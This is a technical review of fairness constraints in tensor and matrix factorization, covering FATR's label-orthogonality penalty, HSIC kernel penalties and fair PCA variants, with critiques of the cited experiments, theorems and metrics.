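$$\hat{x}_{ijk}=\sum_{s=1}^{r-2}a_{is}\,b_{js}\,c_{ks}+\sum_{g=1}^{2}S_{ig}\,u_{jg}\,v_{kg}.$$

In the second sum, $u_{jg}$ represents the user's general attitude to experts in group $g$, and $v_{kg}$ describes the group's standing on the topic. Deleting this sum after an ordinary fit would not be enough, because the ordinary factors can act as proxies. A factor for country music, for example, might still have a higher average among white experts. FATR therefore penalizes the overlap between $A$ and the labels:

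$$\min\;\|X-\hat X\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|S^{\top}A\|^2+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,(\text{sum of all squared factors}).$$

Each entry of $S^{\top}A$ is the sum of one factor over the experts in one group. The $\gamma$ term penalizes large user factors, which prevents the optimizer from lowering the overlap penalty just by rescaling. For example, dividing $A$ by 10 and multiplying the users' factors by 10 would cut the overlap penalty to a hundredth without changing any prediction.

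Zhu and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem that any column not perpendicular to the labels is related to the attribute. A column with the same value for every expert is a counterexample, since it is perpendicular to neither label but reveals nothing about race. The method also relies on the converse, that a perpendicular column is unrelated to the attribute. *Learning Fair Canonical Polyadical Decompositions Using a Kernel Independence Criterion* (Kim and Gittens, 2021) proves that the converse is false.

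### The hybrid algorithm

The algorithm starts from random factors and repeats four steps:

1. Update the factors of users and topics by penalized least squares, one mode at a time.
2. Subtract the label terms from the data and fit $A$ to the remainder by least squares, ignoring the overlap penalty.
3. Reduce the overlap with one step of either gradient descent or Newton's method.
4. Put the label columns back and fill the missing entries with the model's current predictions.

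When the completed tensor hardly changes between rounds, the algorithm deletes the label columns and the corresponding $u$ and $v$, then rebuilds the scores from the ordinary factors.

The choice in step 3 matters a good deal. The overlap penalty has gradient $\lambda SS^{\top}A$ and second derivative $\lambda SS^{\top}$, so the Newton step is

$$A\leftarrow A-(\lambda SS^{\top})^{+}\lambda SS^{\top}A=A-S(S^{\top}S)^{-1}S^{\top}A,$$

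where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse. The weight $\lambda$ cancels. $S^{\top}S$ is a diagonal matrix of group sizes, so the subtracted term replaces each factor value by the average of that factor in the expert's group. The Newton step therefore subtracts group means and leaves $S^{\top}A$ exactly zero. Zhu and colleagues list values of $\lambda$ for this version ranging from 0.00001 to 1, but any positive value would have given the same result.

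A gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the mean of group $g$ by $1-\alpha\lambda n_g$, where $n_g$ is the group's size. In the Twitter test, $\alpha$ was 0.001, $\lambda$ was 1 and each group had 126 experts, so one step removed 12.6% of each mean. The next least-squares fit can restore some of what the step removed. The gradient version therefore corrects the means only partially, and the strength of the correction depends on group size as well as on $\lambda$.

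In the Newton version, the update of $A$ can be split into steps 2 and 3 without making the result worse. Step 4 has filled the tensor, so every expert's least-squares problem uses the same matrix, and subtracting group means from the solutions gives the best $A$ that satisfies $S^{\top}A=0$.

### What the constraint achieves

If $S^{\top}A=0$, every ordinary factor averages zero within each group. For any user $j$ and topic $k$, the mean score of the experts in group $g$ is then

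$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\hat{x}_{ijk}=\sum_{s}\Big(\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}a_{is}\Big)b_{js}c_{ks}=0.$$

The two groups have the same mean score for each user and topic separately. If the users were the sensitive mode, the constraint would therefore rule out the stereotyped job predictions that a penalty on the overall score gap misses.

Because the two label columns add up to a column of ones, FATR's constraint removes each user's overall level of interest in a topic, which has nothing to do with race, along with the difference between groups. This doesn't change the order of experts within a topic, but scores are no longer comparable across topics, and a system that predicts star ratings would have to add the level back.

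On a complete tensor, the squared error in the Newton version splits into a part that only $A$ can fit and a part that only the label columns can fit. The ordinary factors then depend only on what remains after subtracting, for each user and topic, the mean score of the expert's group, so FATR is an ordinary CP decomposition of this group-centred data at rank $r-2$. The label columns influence the recommendations only through the missing entries they help to fill.

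Like the mean-matching penalty, the constraint does not restrict the spread or shape of the scores. Suppose two white experts have the values 6 and 2 on a factor and two non-white experts have 1.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the group means of 4 and 1 leaves 2 and −2 for the white experts and 0.5 and −0.5 for the non-white experts. The first white expert ranks highest for users with a positive weight on the factor, and the second ranks highest for users with a negative weight, so every user's first recommendation is white even though the score gap is zero.

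Zhu, Wang and Caverlee (2020), in *Measuring and Mitigating Item Under-Recommendation Bias in Personalized Ranking Systems*, acknowledge that unbiased scores can still produce biased rankings, and count FATR among the methods that work only on scores. They propose comparing how likely each group's items are to reach the top of a list. In their example, 20 users get one recommendation each, 14 from a group of six items and 6 from a group of four. Each item in the larger group has an 11.7% chance of being recommended to a given user, compared with 7.5% for each item in the smaller group.

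### The Twitter test

The Twitter data cover 589 users, 252 experts and 10 topics, with 16,867 links in about 1.5 million cells. Half of the experts are white, and the white experts have an average of 92 links each, compared with 42 for the others. Links record only interest, so Zhu and colleagues added a random sample of empty cells as negative examples, about one for every ten links. They trained on 70% of the data at rank 20 and recommended 15 experts to each user.

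Recall is the average share of a user's held-out links that the list recovers, and precision is the share of the list that matches a held-out link. The paper reports the score gap and what it calls the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), which compares the groups' whole score distributions. The matrix versions treat each topic separately, and the gap-penalty baselines adapt the earlier penalties on rating gaps.

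| Method | Recall | Precision | KS | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix | 0.3467 | 0.0842 | 0.1660 | 0.0122 |
| Plain tensor | 0.4384 | 0.0958 | 0.3662 | 0.0333 |
| Gap penalty, matrix | 0.1609 | 0.0702 | 0.1521 | 0.0086 |
| Gap penalty, tensor | 0.3003 | 0.0515 | 0.2003 | 0.0171 |
| FATR gradient, matrix | 0.4045 | 0.0891 | 0.0523 | 0.0037 |
| FATR gradient, tensor | 0.4180 | 0.0870 | 0.0195 | 0.0024 |
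| FATR Newton, matrix | 0.3298 | 0.0687 | 0.0245 | 0.0044 |
| FATR Newton, tensor | 0.3975 | 0.0786 | 0.0173 | 0.0029 |

The gradient version of FATR reduced the score gap by 93% compared with plain tensor completion, but lowered recall by 5% and precision by 9%. The Newton version lowered both by about twice as much. Zhu and colleagues describe the Newton version as the fairer of the two, which is true by the KS statistic but not by the score gap. Its score gap over the full tensor should be exactly zero. They report 0.0029, so they probably either measured the gap on only some of the cells or used code that differed from the step printed in the paper.

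FATR probably loses more accuracy relative to the baselines than the table shows. Both versions of FATR include the $\gamma$ penalty on large factors, which the baselines in the table lack. When Zhu and colleagues added this penalty to the baselines, the baselines' recommendations became more accurate but less fair.

The comparison with the gap penalty is not quite fair either. As printed, the penalty compares the groups' average squared scores instead of their average scores, so it targets the wrong quantity. Zhu and colleagues also fitted the penalized model by gradient descent, which they consider inferior to alternating least squares for completing tensors, so the solver may account for some of the lost recall.

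### A wider gap under tensors

For plain completion, moving from a matrix to a tensor improved the recommendations but nearly tripled the score gap, from 0.0122 to 0.0333. The gap also doubled with the gap penalty, but it shrank slightly with FATR. On simulated data, plain tensor completion was also less fair than plain matrix completion.

Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference. One likely reason is that the tensor model gives each expert a single set of factors for all ten topics, so popularity on one topic raises an expert's predicted scores on the others, and white experts are more popular on average. Separate matrices cannot carry popularity across topics. The correlations between expert factors and race are consistent with this explanation. Their absolute values, summed over 36 pairs of a factor and a label, were 8.77 in the plain tensor and 1.91 in the plain matrix, or about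 0.24 and 0.05 per pair.

Part of the difference could also come from the scale of the scores. Doubling all scores doubles the score gap without changing any recommendation, and the paper does not report the size of the scores under each model.

### How far to trust the measurements

Every figure in the table is an average of three runs, with no indication of how much the runs varied. The plain matrix results give some idea of the uncertainty. *Fairness-Aware Recommendation of Information Curators* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper on the same data, reports a recall of 0.4128 for the plain matrix method, compared with 0.3467 in the table, and a precision of 0.0942, compared with 0.0842. The two papers report identical results for the other five methods they share.

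This discrepancy changes two conclusions. Removing race from the matrix model by gradient descent appears to raise recall by 17% with the lower figure, but lowers it by 2% with the higher one, which is much more plausible for a constraint. Using the higher figure also reduces the tensor's recall advantage over the plain matrix from 26% to 6%.

The printed formula for the KS measure cannot be right. Zhu and colleagues describe the measure as the area between two cumulative distributions. The formula instead divides the range of scores into 50 intervals, multiplies each group's share of scores in an interval by the interval's width, sums the products for each group, and takes the difference between the two sums. Each group's shares add up to 1, so both sums equal the width of one interval and the difference is always zero.

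Using cumulative shares would not fix the formula, because the formula takes the absolute value only after summing. Stretches where one curve is higher would cancel stretches where the other is. The result would be the difference between the two means, which is the score gap, but the KS values in the table are about 6 to 18 times as large as the score gaps. The code may have computed the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. The column probably reflects differences in distribution, but nobody could reproduce its values from the paper.

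Zhu and colleagues got the race labels by running the face-analysis service Face++ on the experts' images. FATR equalizes the means of the labelled groups, so errors in the labels leave part of the true gap in place. If two groups are the same size, a share $e$ of each is mislabelled, and the errors are unrelated to the factors, then a fraction $4e(1-e)$ of the true gap remains. With one label in ten wrong, 36% of the true gap remains even though the measured gap is zero.

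The experiments also don't measure the share of non-white experts among the 15 recommended, which would be the most direct measurement. The average user has links to 29 of the 2,520 combinations of expert and topic, so a mean over all combinations mostly reflects ones that would never be recommended.

### Films and simulated experts

The MovieLens test has no third dimension, so it uses only the matrix versions. The sensitive attribute is whether a film appeared before 1996. The data contain 671 users, 373 old films and 323 new ones, and ratings above 3.5 count as positive. Old films have 20,387 positive ratings and new ones 15,579. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence of bias, but most of the difference arises because there are more old films. Old films average 55 positive ratings each, and new ones average 48.

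Plain factorization gave the most accurate recommendations. Both versions of FATR were nearly as accurate, while the gap penalty was much less accurate. All three corrections greatly reduced the KS measure, and FATR reduced the score gap much more than the penalty did.

For the simulations, Zhu and colleagues generated 200 users, 100 experts and 5 topics from 30 factors, one of which was the expert's group. Half of the experts belonged to the protected group, but the simulations set its share of positive links to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% by changing the strength of the group factor. Zhu and colleagues also varied the data's density between 1% and 3%.

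At a density of 2%, the gradient version's loss in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, grew with the bias:

| Protected group's share of links | Loss in F1 compared with plain tensor |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0015 |
| 30% | 0.0031 |
| 20% | 0.0034 |
| 10% | 0.0041 |

The loss should grow this way because group membership helps predict held-out links that contain the same bias. FATR reduced unfairness at every level of bias and density. In the most biased data, denser observations increased unfairness, so collecting more data of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

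These simulations favour FATR because they put the whole group effect into one factor and draw the others independently of the group. Deleting the label columns therefore removes exactly what the simulation added. Real proxies, such as topics on which one group is more active, would be harder to separate. The simulations could also have tested whether FATR recovers the links users would have made without the bias, but Zhu and colleagues scored the recommendations only against biased links.

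### Several attributes and categories

An attribute with $c$ categories takes $c$ label columns, and further attributes add more columns. More than one mode can have labels. For example, a system could protect experts by race and sex and also protect topics that have few experts. A gap penalty designed for two groups is harder to extend to these cases.

With several attributes, the Newton step predicts each factor from all the labels by least squares and subtracts the prediction. This makes every factor average zero for each race and each sex, but not for each combination. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and a factor is +1 for Black women and white men and −1 for everyone else. The factor already averages zero for both races and both sexes, so the constraint does not change it, even though Black women and Black men differ by 2. Using one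 label column per combination would correct this, which for three races and two sexes means six columns instead of five.

Zhu and colleagues tested the five-column version on the Twitter experts, of whom 126 were white, 80 Asian and 46 African-American. (Their counts of 163 men and 83 women add up to 246, six fewer than the counts by race.) They raised the rank from 20 to 25 to make room for the labels. Accuracy stayed fairly close to that of plain tensor completion. The Newton version improved fairness for both attributes, while the gradient version worked well for race but poorly for sex.

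They suspect insufficient tuning, and the settings support this. The product of learning rate and $\lambda$ was 0.0001, a tenth of its value in the test with one attribute, so each gradient step could remove less than 3% of the overlap with the labels. The Newton version has no such setting.

### The same constraint in PCA

The fair PCA of Kleindessner and colleagues, which hides the group instead of balancing errors, imposes nearly the same condition. Let $X$ have one row per person, let $V$ be the projection, and let $z$ be the vector of 0–1 group labels minus its average. The method finds the best $V$ such that

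$$z^{\top}XV=0.$$

$XV$ is the factor matrix, so this is FATR's constraint with a centred label. With centring, the group averages must be equal but need not be zero, which preserves the common level that FATR removes.

FATR satisfies the constraint by subtracting group means from the factors, so it requires the group label of everyone it scores. Fair PCA must compute a person's factors from their features alone, so it discards the direction $X^{\top}z$, along which the group averages differ, and runs ordinary PCA in the remaining dimensions. It can process a new person without a group label, but it loses any variation within groups along that direction. With $m$ groups, it generally loses $m-1$ directions.

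In the 100-person table, each row equals its group's average. Subtracting group means would therefore set everyone's factors to zero, while fair PCA gives everyone the same non-zero factor.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor of the group can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if all groups have the same mean. Equal means are sufficient because of Jensen's inequality. A linear predictor's average loss within a group is at least its loss at the group's mean, so if all groups share that mean, always guessing the predictor's output there does at least as well. Equal means are also equivalent to every linear function having the same average output in each group. The Newton version of FATR provides this guarantee for a recommender's scores, since a score is a linear function of the expert's factors once the user and topic are fixed.

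The same paper derives the linear edit that equalizes the group means while changing the data as little as possible. The edit rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the group, and reverses the rescaling. Fair PCA also equalizes the group means but changes the data more than necessary.

Even when the groups have equal means, nonlinear predictors can still exploit differences in their spread. Kleindessner and colleagues prove that equal means hide group membership completely if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. For other cases, they offer a variant that also brings the groups' covariance matrices closer. They tested both versions on census records with 97 features, training classifiers to predict income from ten factors. The parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of positive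 predictions.

| Projection | Variance kept | Linear classifier: accuracy, parity gap | Kernel classifier: accuracy, parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 21.8% | 82.7%, 0.18 | 93.6%, 0.16 |
| Fair PCA | 19.6% | 81.3%, 0.04 | 93.4%, 0.16 |
| Strongest covariance matching | 12.8% | 75.1%, 0.00 | 86.9%, 0.09 |

Fair PCA removed most of the linear classifier's gap with little loss of accuracy, but it did not change the gap of the kernel classifier, which can draw curved boundaries. Matching covariances reduced the kernel classifier's gap to 0.09 but lowered accuracy by almost 7 points. The linear classifier's perfect result is misleading. About 24.9% of people in the data have the higher income, so a classifier that always predicts the lower one is right 75.1% of the time and treats both groups identically.

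The remaining gap of 0.04 under fair PCA does not contradict the theorem, because groups with equal average outputs can still have different shares above a threshold. He, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the projection, so the averages may differ for new people.

### When the group and the outcome are related

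He and colleagues prove that equalizing overall means has a further cost when the group is associated with the outcome of interest. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of two groups with a positive outcome. Suppose a score averages $m_1$ for people with a positive outcome and $m_0$ for the rest, whatever their group. The groups' overall averages then differ by

$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

If the groups have different outcome rates, this is zero only when $m_1=m_0$, in which case the score does not distinguish between the outcomes on average. A score with equal overall means for the groups must therefore either have no linear relationship with the outcome or have different group means among people with the same outcome.

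In the Twitter data, the outcome is a link between a user and an expert on a topic. Links fill 1.6% of the cells for white experts and 0.7% for other experts. The conflict is therefore mild, since a difference between the groups of about 1% of $m_1-m_0$ among cells with the same outcome would equalize the overall means.

The association can be much stronger in medicine. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays in which the outcome was a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After they equalized the overall means, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative equalizes the means separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy that linear models had lost, and it revealed about as much about the tube within each diagnosis as the overall correction did. However,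 it requires both the diagnosis and the sensitive attribute for every patient in the fitting data, and the factors can still reveal whatever the diagnosis implies about the tube.

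## Kernel penalties for independence between factors and group

FATR tries to hide the group by making the factors perpendicular to the group labels. Kim and Gittens show with six entities and one factor that this isn't enough:

| Entity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Group | A | B | B | A | A | A |

The factor sums to zero in each group, so FATR's overlap penalty is zero. But the factor's absolute value is 1 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B, so a classifier that uses the absolute value identifies the group every time. Kim and Gittens therefore replace the overlap penalty with one that responds to any kind of dependence between factors and group.

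### Measuring dependence with kernels

Two variables are independent exactly when every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other. An ordinary covariance measures the relationship between only one pair of functions. For the six entities, the covariance between the factor and a 0–1 label for group A is zero, but the covariance between the factor's square and the label is 2/9. A penalty on squares would detect this dependence but miss other kinds, so a general measure has to cover a very large family of functions.

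Kernels make that possible. A kernel $k(x,y)$ measures how similar two values are, and it equals the dot product of two lists of features, one computed from $x$ and the other from $y$. For single numbers, the Gaussian kernel with width parameter 1 is

$$k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2}=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\phi_j(x)\,\phi_j(y),\qquad \phi_j(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2^j}{j!}}\;x^j e^{-x^2}.$$

The list of features is infinite and includes a damped version of every power of $x$. The feature with $j=2$ is 0 for group B and 0.52 for everyone in group A.

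Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced the measure that Kim and Gittens use, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It is the sum of the squared covariances between all features of one variable and all features of the other. Nobody has to write out the features, because the sum depends only on the kernel values. Let $K_A$ hold the kernel values between the factor vectors of every pair of entities, and let $K_S$ hold those between their group labels. For $n$ entities,

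$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(\tilde K_A)_{ij}(\tilde K_S)_{ij},\qquad \tilde K=HKH,\quad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}.$$

Multiplying by $H$ on both sides, called centring, subtracts the mean of each row and column and adds back the overall mean. This has the same effect as subtracting each feature's mean.

If both kernels are plain dot products, the formula gives the sum of squared ordinary covariances. Kim and Gittens call this linear version HSIC and the Gaussian version KHSIC. The linear version is zero for the six entities.

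With two groups, the Gaussian version is easy to compute by hand. The labels are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the label kernel is 1 within a group and $e^{-2}$ between groups. If one group has a share $p$ of the entities, the formula reduces to

$$\text{HSIC}=2(1-e^{-2})\,p^2(1-p)^2\,D^2,$$

where $D^2$ is the average similarity within one group, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them. In group A, half of the pairs have the same factor value and half have opposite values, so the average similarity is $(1+e^{-4})/2=0.509$. It is 1 within group B and $e^{-1}=0.368$ between the groups. $D^2$ is therefore 0.773, the constant in front is 0.0854, and HSIC is 0.066.

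This number is hard to interpret alone. The factor determines the group completely, yet the value is far below 1. *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test* (2025) notes that HSIC does not reach 1 even in such cases. The value also depends on the kernel. *FairSplit* (2026), a method for fair classification, uses a Gaussian kernel for the learned vectors but a plain dot product for the labels. The dot product loses no information when the groups are categories, because every function of a category is a weighted sum of its 0–1 labels, but it raises the value for the six entities to 0.076.

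When HSIC is used as a penalty, the factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ also weakens it for groups of unequal size. For the same difference $D^2$, a minority of 10% produces about an eighth of the penalty that two equal groups would. An analyst who reuses a penalty weight from balanced data will therefore protect a small minority much less.

### The penalized CP decomposition

Let $A$ be the factor matrix of the sensitive mode, with one row per entity, and let $B$ and $C$ be the other two factor matrices of an $n\times J\times K$ tensor. Kim and Gittens minimize

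$$\frac{1}{nJK}\,\|X-\hat X\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{n^2}\,\langle\tilde K_A,\tilde K_S\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the sum of products in the HSIC formula. The algorithm starts from random factors. In each round it takes gradient steps on $A$ using both terms, then on $B$ and on $C$ using the reconstruction error alone, since the penalty does not depend on them. One step per matrix is enough in principle, but 200 steps on each before moving to the next gave better results.

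The printed steps omit the division by $nJK$. Kim and Gittens report a learning rate of 3 for unpenalized fitting, and undivided steps would overshoot and diverge at that rate, so the code presumably keeps the division.

The penalty compares every pair of entities, so the computation grows with the square of the number of entities, $n$. The label matrix needs computing only once, but each gradient step on $A$ needs all $n^2$ kernel values, each of which takes about $r$ operations for rank $r$. For 200 entities, the kernel matrix has 40,000 entries, far fewer than the two million in the main experiment's tensor. For 1,473 survey respondents with nine answers each, it has 164 times as many entries as the data. For a million users, it would take up eight terabytes at eight bytes per entry.

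Random features avoid the large matrix by approximating the Gaussian kernel with dot products between lists of a few hundred or thousand randomly chosen cosines of the factors. $D^2$ becomes the squared distance between the groups' average lists, and the computation grows in proportion to $n$. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to remove group differences from the internal representations of neural networks, and it would work equally well in a CP penalty.

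### What a small value guarantees

With a Gaussian kernel, an HSIC of zero implies independence. For a fixed list of entities, independence means that both groups have the same distribution of factor vectors, which is impossible if every entity has a distinct vector. In practice the value stays above zero, so what matters is what a small value guarantees.

Kim and Gittens' answer is a theorem that bounds the difference between joint and separate probabilities:

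$$\left|\Pr(a\in\mathcal A,\;s\in\mathcal B)-\Pr(a\in\mathcal A)\Pr(s\in\mathcal B)\right|\le\rho .$$

Here $a$ is an entity's factor vector, $s$ is its group, $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$ are any sets of values, and $\rho$ is the value from the matrix formula. The paper's own six-entity example contradicts the bound. A third of the entities have the factor value 0, and those same entities make up group B. The joint proportion is therefore 1/3, while the product of the separate proportions is 1/9. The difference is 2/9, or 0.222, more than three times the claimed limit of 0.066.

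The theorem would also limit a classifier's departure from demographic parity to $\rho$ divided by the smallest group's share. For the six entities this limit is 0.2, but a classifier that accepts every entity whose factor is 0 accepts all of group B and only a third of all entities, a difference of 0.67.

One cause is that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the functions it uses. It defines $\rho$ as the largest covariance between a function of the factors and a function of the group, over all functions that the kernels can represent. Doubling a function doubles the covariance, so this maximum is infinite if there is any dependence. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) restricts both functions to a norm of 1, where the norm measures how large and how jagged a function is. The proof instead approximates a function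 that jumps between 0 and 1 and treats its norm as if it were at most 1.

The theorem also wrongly equates a maximum with a sum of squares. The maximum at norm 1 is a different measure, the constrained covariance, described in *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence* (Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues, 2005). With only two groups, the sum of squares has a single non-zero term, so the maximum, here 0.257, is the square root of HSIC.

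A correct bound multiplies this maximum by the norms of the two functions. For the six entities, the smoothest function that equals 1 when the factor is 0 and equals 0 when it is ±1 has norm 1.167. The corresponding function for the group has norm 1.009. The bound is then 1.167 × 1.009 × 0.257 = 0.303, which does exceed 0.222.

### Rescaling the factors

The missing norms are a practical problem because a CP model can shrink $A$ and enlarge $B$ without changing any prediction. The group stays just as easy to identify, but the kernel measures change enormously:

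| Quantity for the six entities | Original factors | $A$ divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 0.066 | 0.000025 |
| Normalized HSIC | 0.46 | 0.005 |
| Largest covariance at norm 1 | 0.257 | 0.005 |
| Norm of the function that detects a factor of 0 | 1.17 | 71 |
| Corrected bound | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| True difference in probabilities | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Normalized HSIC, which Kim and Gittens plot in their results, is HSIC divided by the sizes of the two centred kernel matrices. It also falls almost a hundredfold, so normalizing doesn't solve the problem. Only the corrected bound stays above the true difference, because the norm of the detecting function rises as the factors shrink.

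Enlarging the factors can also lower the penalty. If no two entities have the same vector, their pairwise similarities approach zero as the distances between them grow, and HSIC falls to about 0.002 for two groups of 100. Nothing in the objective prevents either change. FATR's penalty on large factors would discourage rescaling, as would fixing the length of each column of $A$ or scaling the kernel's width with the typical distance between entities.

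### Synthetic and survey data

Kim and Gittens built a 200 × 100 × 100 tensor from ten factors. Half of the 200 entities had factors drawn from normal distributions with means of 1 to 10, and the other half had factors drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They fitted rank-8 models with no penalty, FATR's overlap penalty, linear HSIC or Gaussian HSIC. They then used a neural network to predict each entity's group from its row of $A$. Their unfairness score is the network's accuracy minus 0.5, so it is 0 for random guessing between equal groups and 0.5 for perfect prediction.

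The paper presents these results only as plots. Driving FATR's overlap to zero did not reduce the unfairness score, but the score fell as the Gaussian penalty's normalized HSIC approached zero. On average over five runs, the Gaussian penalty gave a lower reconstruction error and less unfairness than the linear penalty, and FATR raised the error without improving fairness.

Kim and Gittens conclude that fairness on these data requires a considerably worse fit. This is unavoidable because of how the tensor was constructed. Factors that are independent of group must at least have the same average in both groups, and about 41% of the tensor's sum of squares comes from the difference between the groups' averages. A model with such factors must therefore have a relative error of at least 64%, the square root of 0.41, at any rank.

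FATR's error is high for a similar reason, since its constraint also removes the level that the groups share. If the overlap were exactly zero, the relative error would be at least 99.8%. Zhu and colleagues gave FATR separate label columns to absorb the group averages during fitting, but the objective that Kim and Gittens print for FATR has no such columns. Their comparison therefore tests only the overlap penalty, on data that consists almost entirely of group averages.

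The real data come from a survey of 1,473 Indonesian women about contraception. The data have nine features per woman and form a matrix rather than a tensor, and Kim and Gittens factorized this matrix at rank 6. The sensitive attribute was whether a woman worked, and 74.9% of the women were in the same category. Both versions of HSIC minimized the unfairness score with little loss of fit, while FATR again raised the error without making the factors fairer. The linear penalty performed about as well as the Gaussian one, so the extra computation for the kernel matrix had no clear benefit in this test.

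Both data sets were fully observed, and the paper leaves completion to future work. Ahn and colleagues warn that such penalties can raise completion error because the sensitive attribute often helps predict missing entries.

### Testing factors with a classifier

If a classifier can predict the group of entities it has not seen from their factors, this shows that the factors contain information about the group. A classifier's failure is much weaker evidence that they don't, because another classifier might succeed. Kim and Gittens used only one kind of classifier, a network with a single hidden layer of 1,500 units, trained for 100 passes through the data at a fixed learning rate.

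Such a network is sensitive to the scale of its inputs. If the penalty makes the factors small, a network trained for a fixed number of steps may fail to learn from them even though they still identify the group. Kleindessner and colleagues use this effect deliberately in a variant of fair PCA that adds a scaled-down copy of the ordinary factors to the fair ones. The copy contains all the original information, but a model with a penalty on large weights cannot easily use it. Kim and Gittens do not report the size of their factors, so shrinkage could account for part of the improvement in the unfairness score. Rescaling each factor to the same spread before training the classifier would rule this out.

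Accuracy can also miss differences between groups of unequal size. In the survey, a classifier that always guesses the majority is right 74.9% of the time, for an unfairness score of 0.249. A classifier can do better only if some factor values are at least three times as common in the minority as in the majority. Suppose a factor is high for 90% of the minority and 45% of the majority. The best classifier would still guess the majority for everyone, and the score would stay at 0.249. But a model that accepted people with a high factor would accept the minority at twice the rate of the majority. Testing on equal numbers from each group would detect such differences.

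Kernel methods need tests with several kinds of classifier because their protection can be limited to one kernel. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) removed gender from the features of a chosen kernel and largely prevented classifiers with the same kernel from recovering it, but other nonlinear classifiers still could. Akbari and colleagues explain that such methods equalize only what a linear function of the kernel features can detect. Applying a Gaussian HSIC penalty to the final factors is stricter because it covers nonlinear functions of those factors.

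### Kernels on the inputs

This difference divides the matrix methods. Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, introduced a fair alternative to PCA before either FATR or the CP penalty appeared. For centred data $X$ and sensitive attributes $S$, their projection $V$ maximizes

$$\frac{\text{HSIC}(XV,X)}{\text{HSIC}(XV,S)}$$

with the linear version of HSIC in both places. The solution comes from a single eigenvalue calculation and can handle several attributes at once. Kim and Gittens object that a ratio offers no way to choose how much fit to give up for fairness.

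The formula also has a problem when the only attribute is binary. The covariance between $X$ and the attribute then lies along one direction, so the denominator is zero for every direction perpendicular to it. The ratio is infinite for all of these, so it cannot show which ones preserve most of the data. Adding a small constant to the denominator would fix this, although the paper does not include one.

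The kernel version of the method replaces each person's data with kernel features and seeks a projection of those features. The kernel acts on the inputs, and the method uses the factors only through their ordinary covariances with the group's features. The factors can therefore be nonlinear functions of the data, but the method still equalizes only their group averages. The same is true of the kernel version of fair PCA by Kleindessner and colleagues, which takes time proportional to $n^3$.

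This method can achieve little, as the six entities show. They occupy three points in the space of Gaussian kernel features, one for each factor value. Removing the direction that separates the group averages moves group B's point halfway between group A's two points. After centring, the one remaining factor is proportional to 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 1, as in the original counterexample.

The simplest form of KINDER does the same on these six values, since it also removes differences between group averages in a space of kernel features. Mogharabin and colleagues also offer higher-order versions that remove differences in covariance, and the second-order version would give all six entities the same vector. Their guarantee for every function of the cleaned factors assumes an affine model of the data, which the six entities don't satisfy.

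Pérez-Suay and colleagues tested their methods on 123 binary features from census records. They used the factors to predict each person's income from that of their nearest neighbour. When both sex and race were sensitive, the fair factors gave classification errors similar to those of ordinary PCA, but their dependence on sex and race was several orders of magnitude lower. The plotted errors lie between about 20% and 30%. Predicting the lower income for everyone gives an error of about 25%, so the errors in the upper part of that range are no better than this baseline.

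*PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to partial least squares, which builds factors to predict a known outcome. The method chooses each new factor to maximize its squared covariance with the outcome minus $\eta$ times its squared covariance with the sensitive attribute. The kernel version again applies the kernel to the inputs. The table compares results with no penalty and with $\eta=10$ on three of the six data sets.

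| Data | Covariance with group | Covariance with outcome | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.135 → 0.002 | 0.323 → 0.203 | 0.789 → 0.803 |
| Law school | 0.032 → 0.000 | 0.039 → 0.002 | 0.240 → 0.474 |
| Diabetes | 0.007 → 0.000 | 0.034 → 0.029 | 0.744 → 0.744 |

Removing the group information caused almost no loss in the diabetes data. In the law school data, it doubled the reconstruction error and removed 95% of the squared covariance with the outcome. The loss varies so much between data sets that an analyst cannot assume it is mild without measuring it. De-Diego and colleagues recommend keeping $\eta$ near 1.

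### PCA with a kernel distance between groups

In *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) apply the kernel to the factors. They look for the projection that keeps the most variance while making $D$ zero, where $D$ is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the groups' average kernel features. For two groups, HSIC is a constant times $D^2$, so their constraint and the penalty of Kim and Gittens target the same quantity.

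Their method is also better protected against rescaling. The columns of the projection must have length 1 and be perpendicular, so the factors cannot shrink or grow arbitrarily. The kernel's width is the median distance between people after ordinary PCA, so it adapts to the scale of the data.

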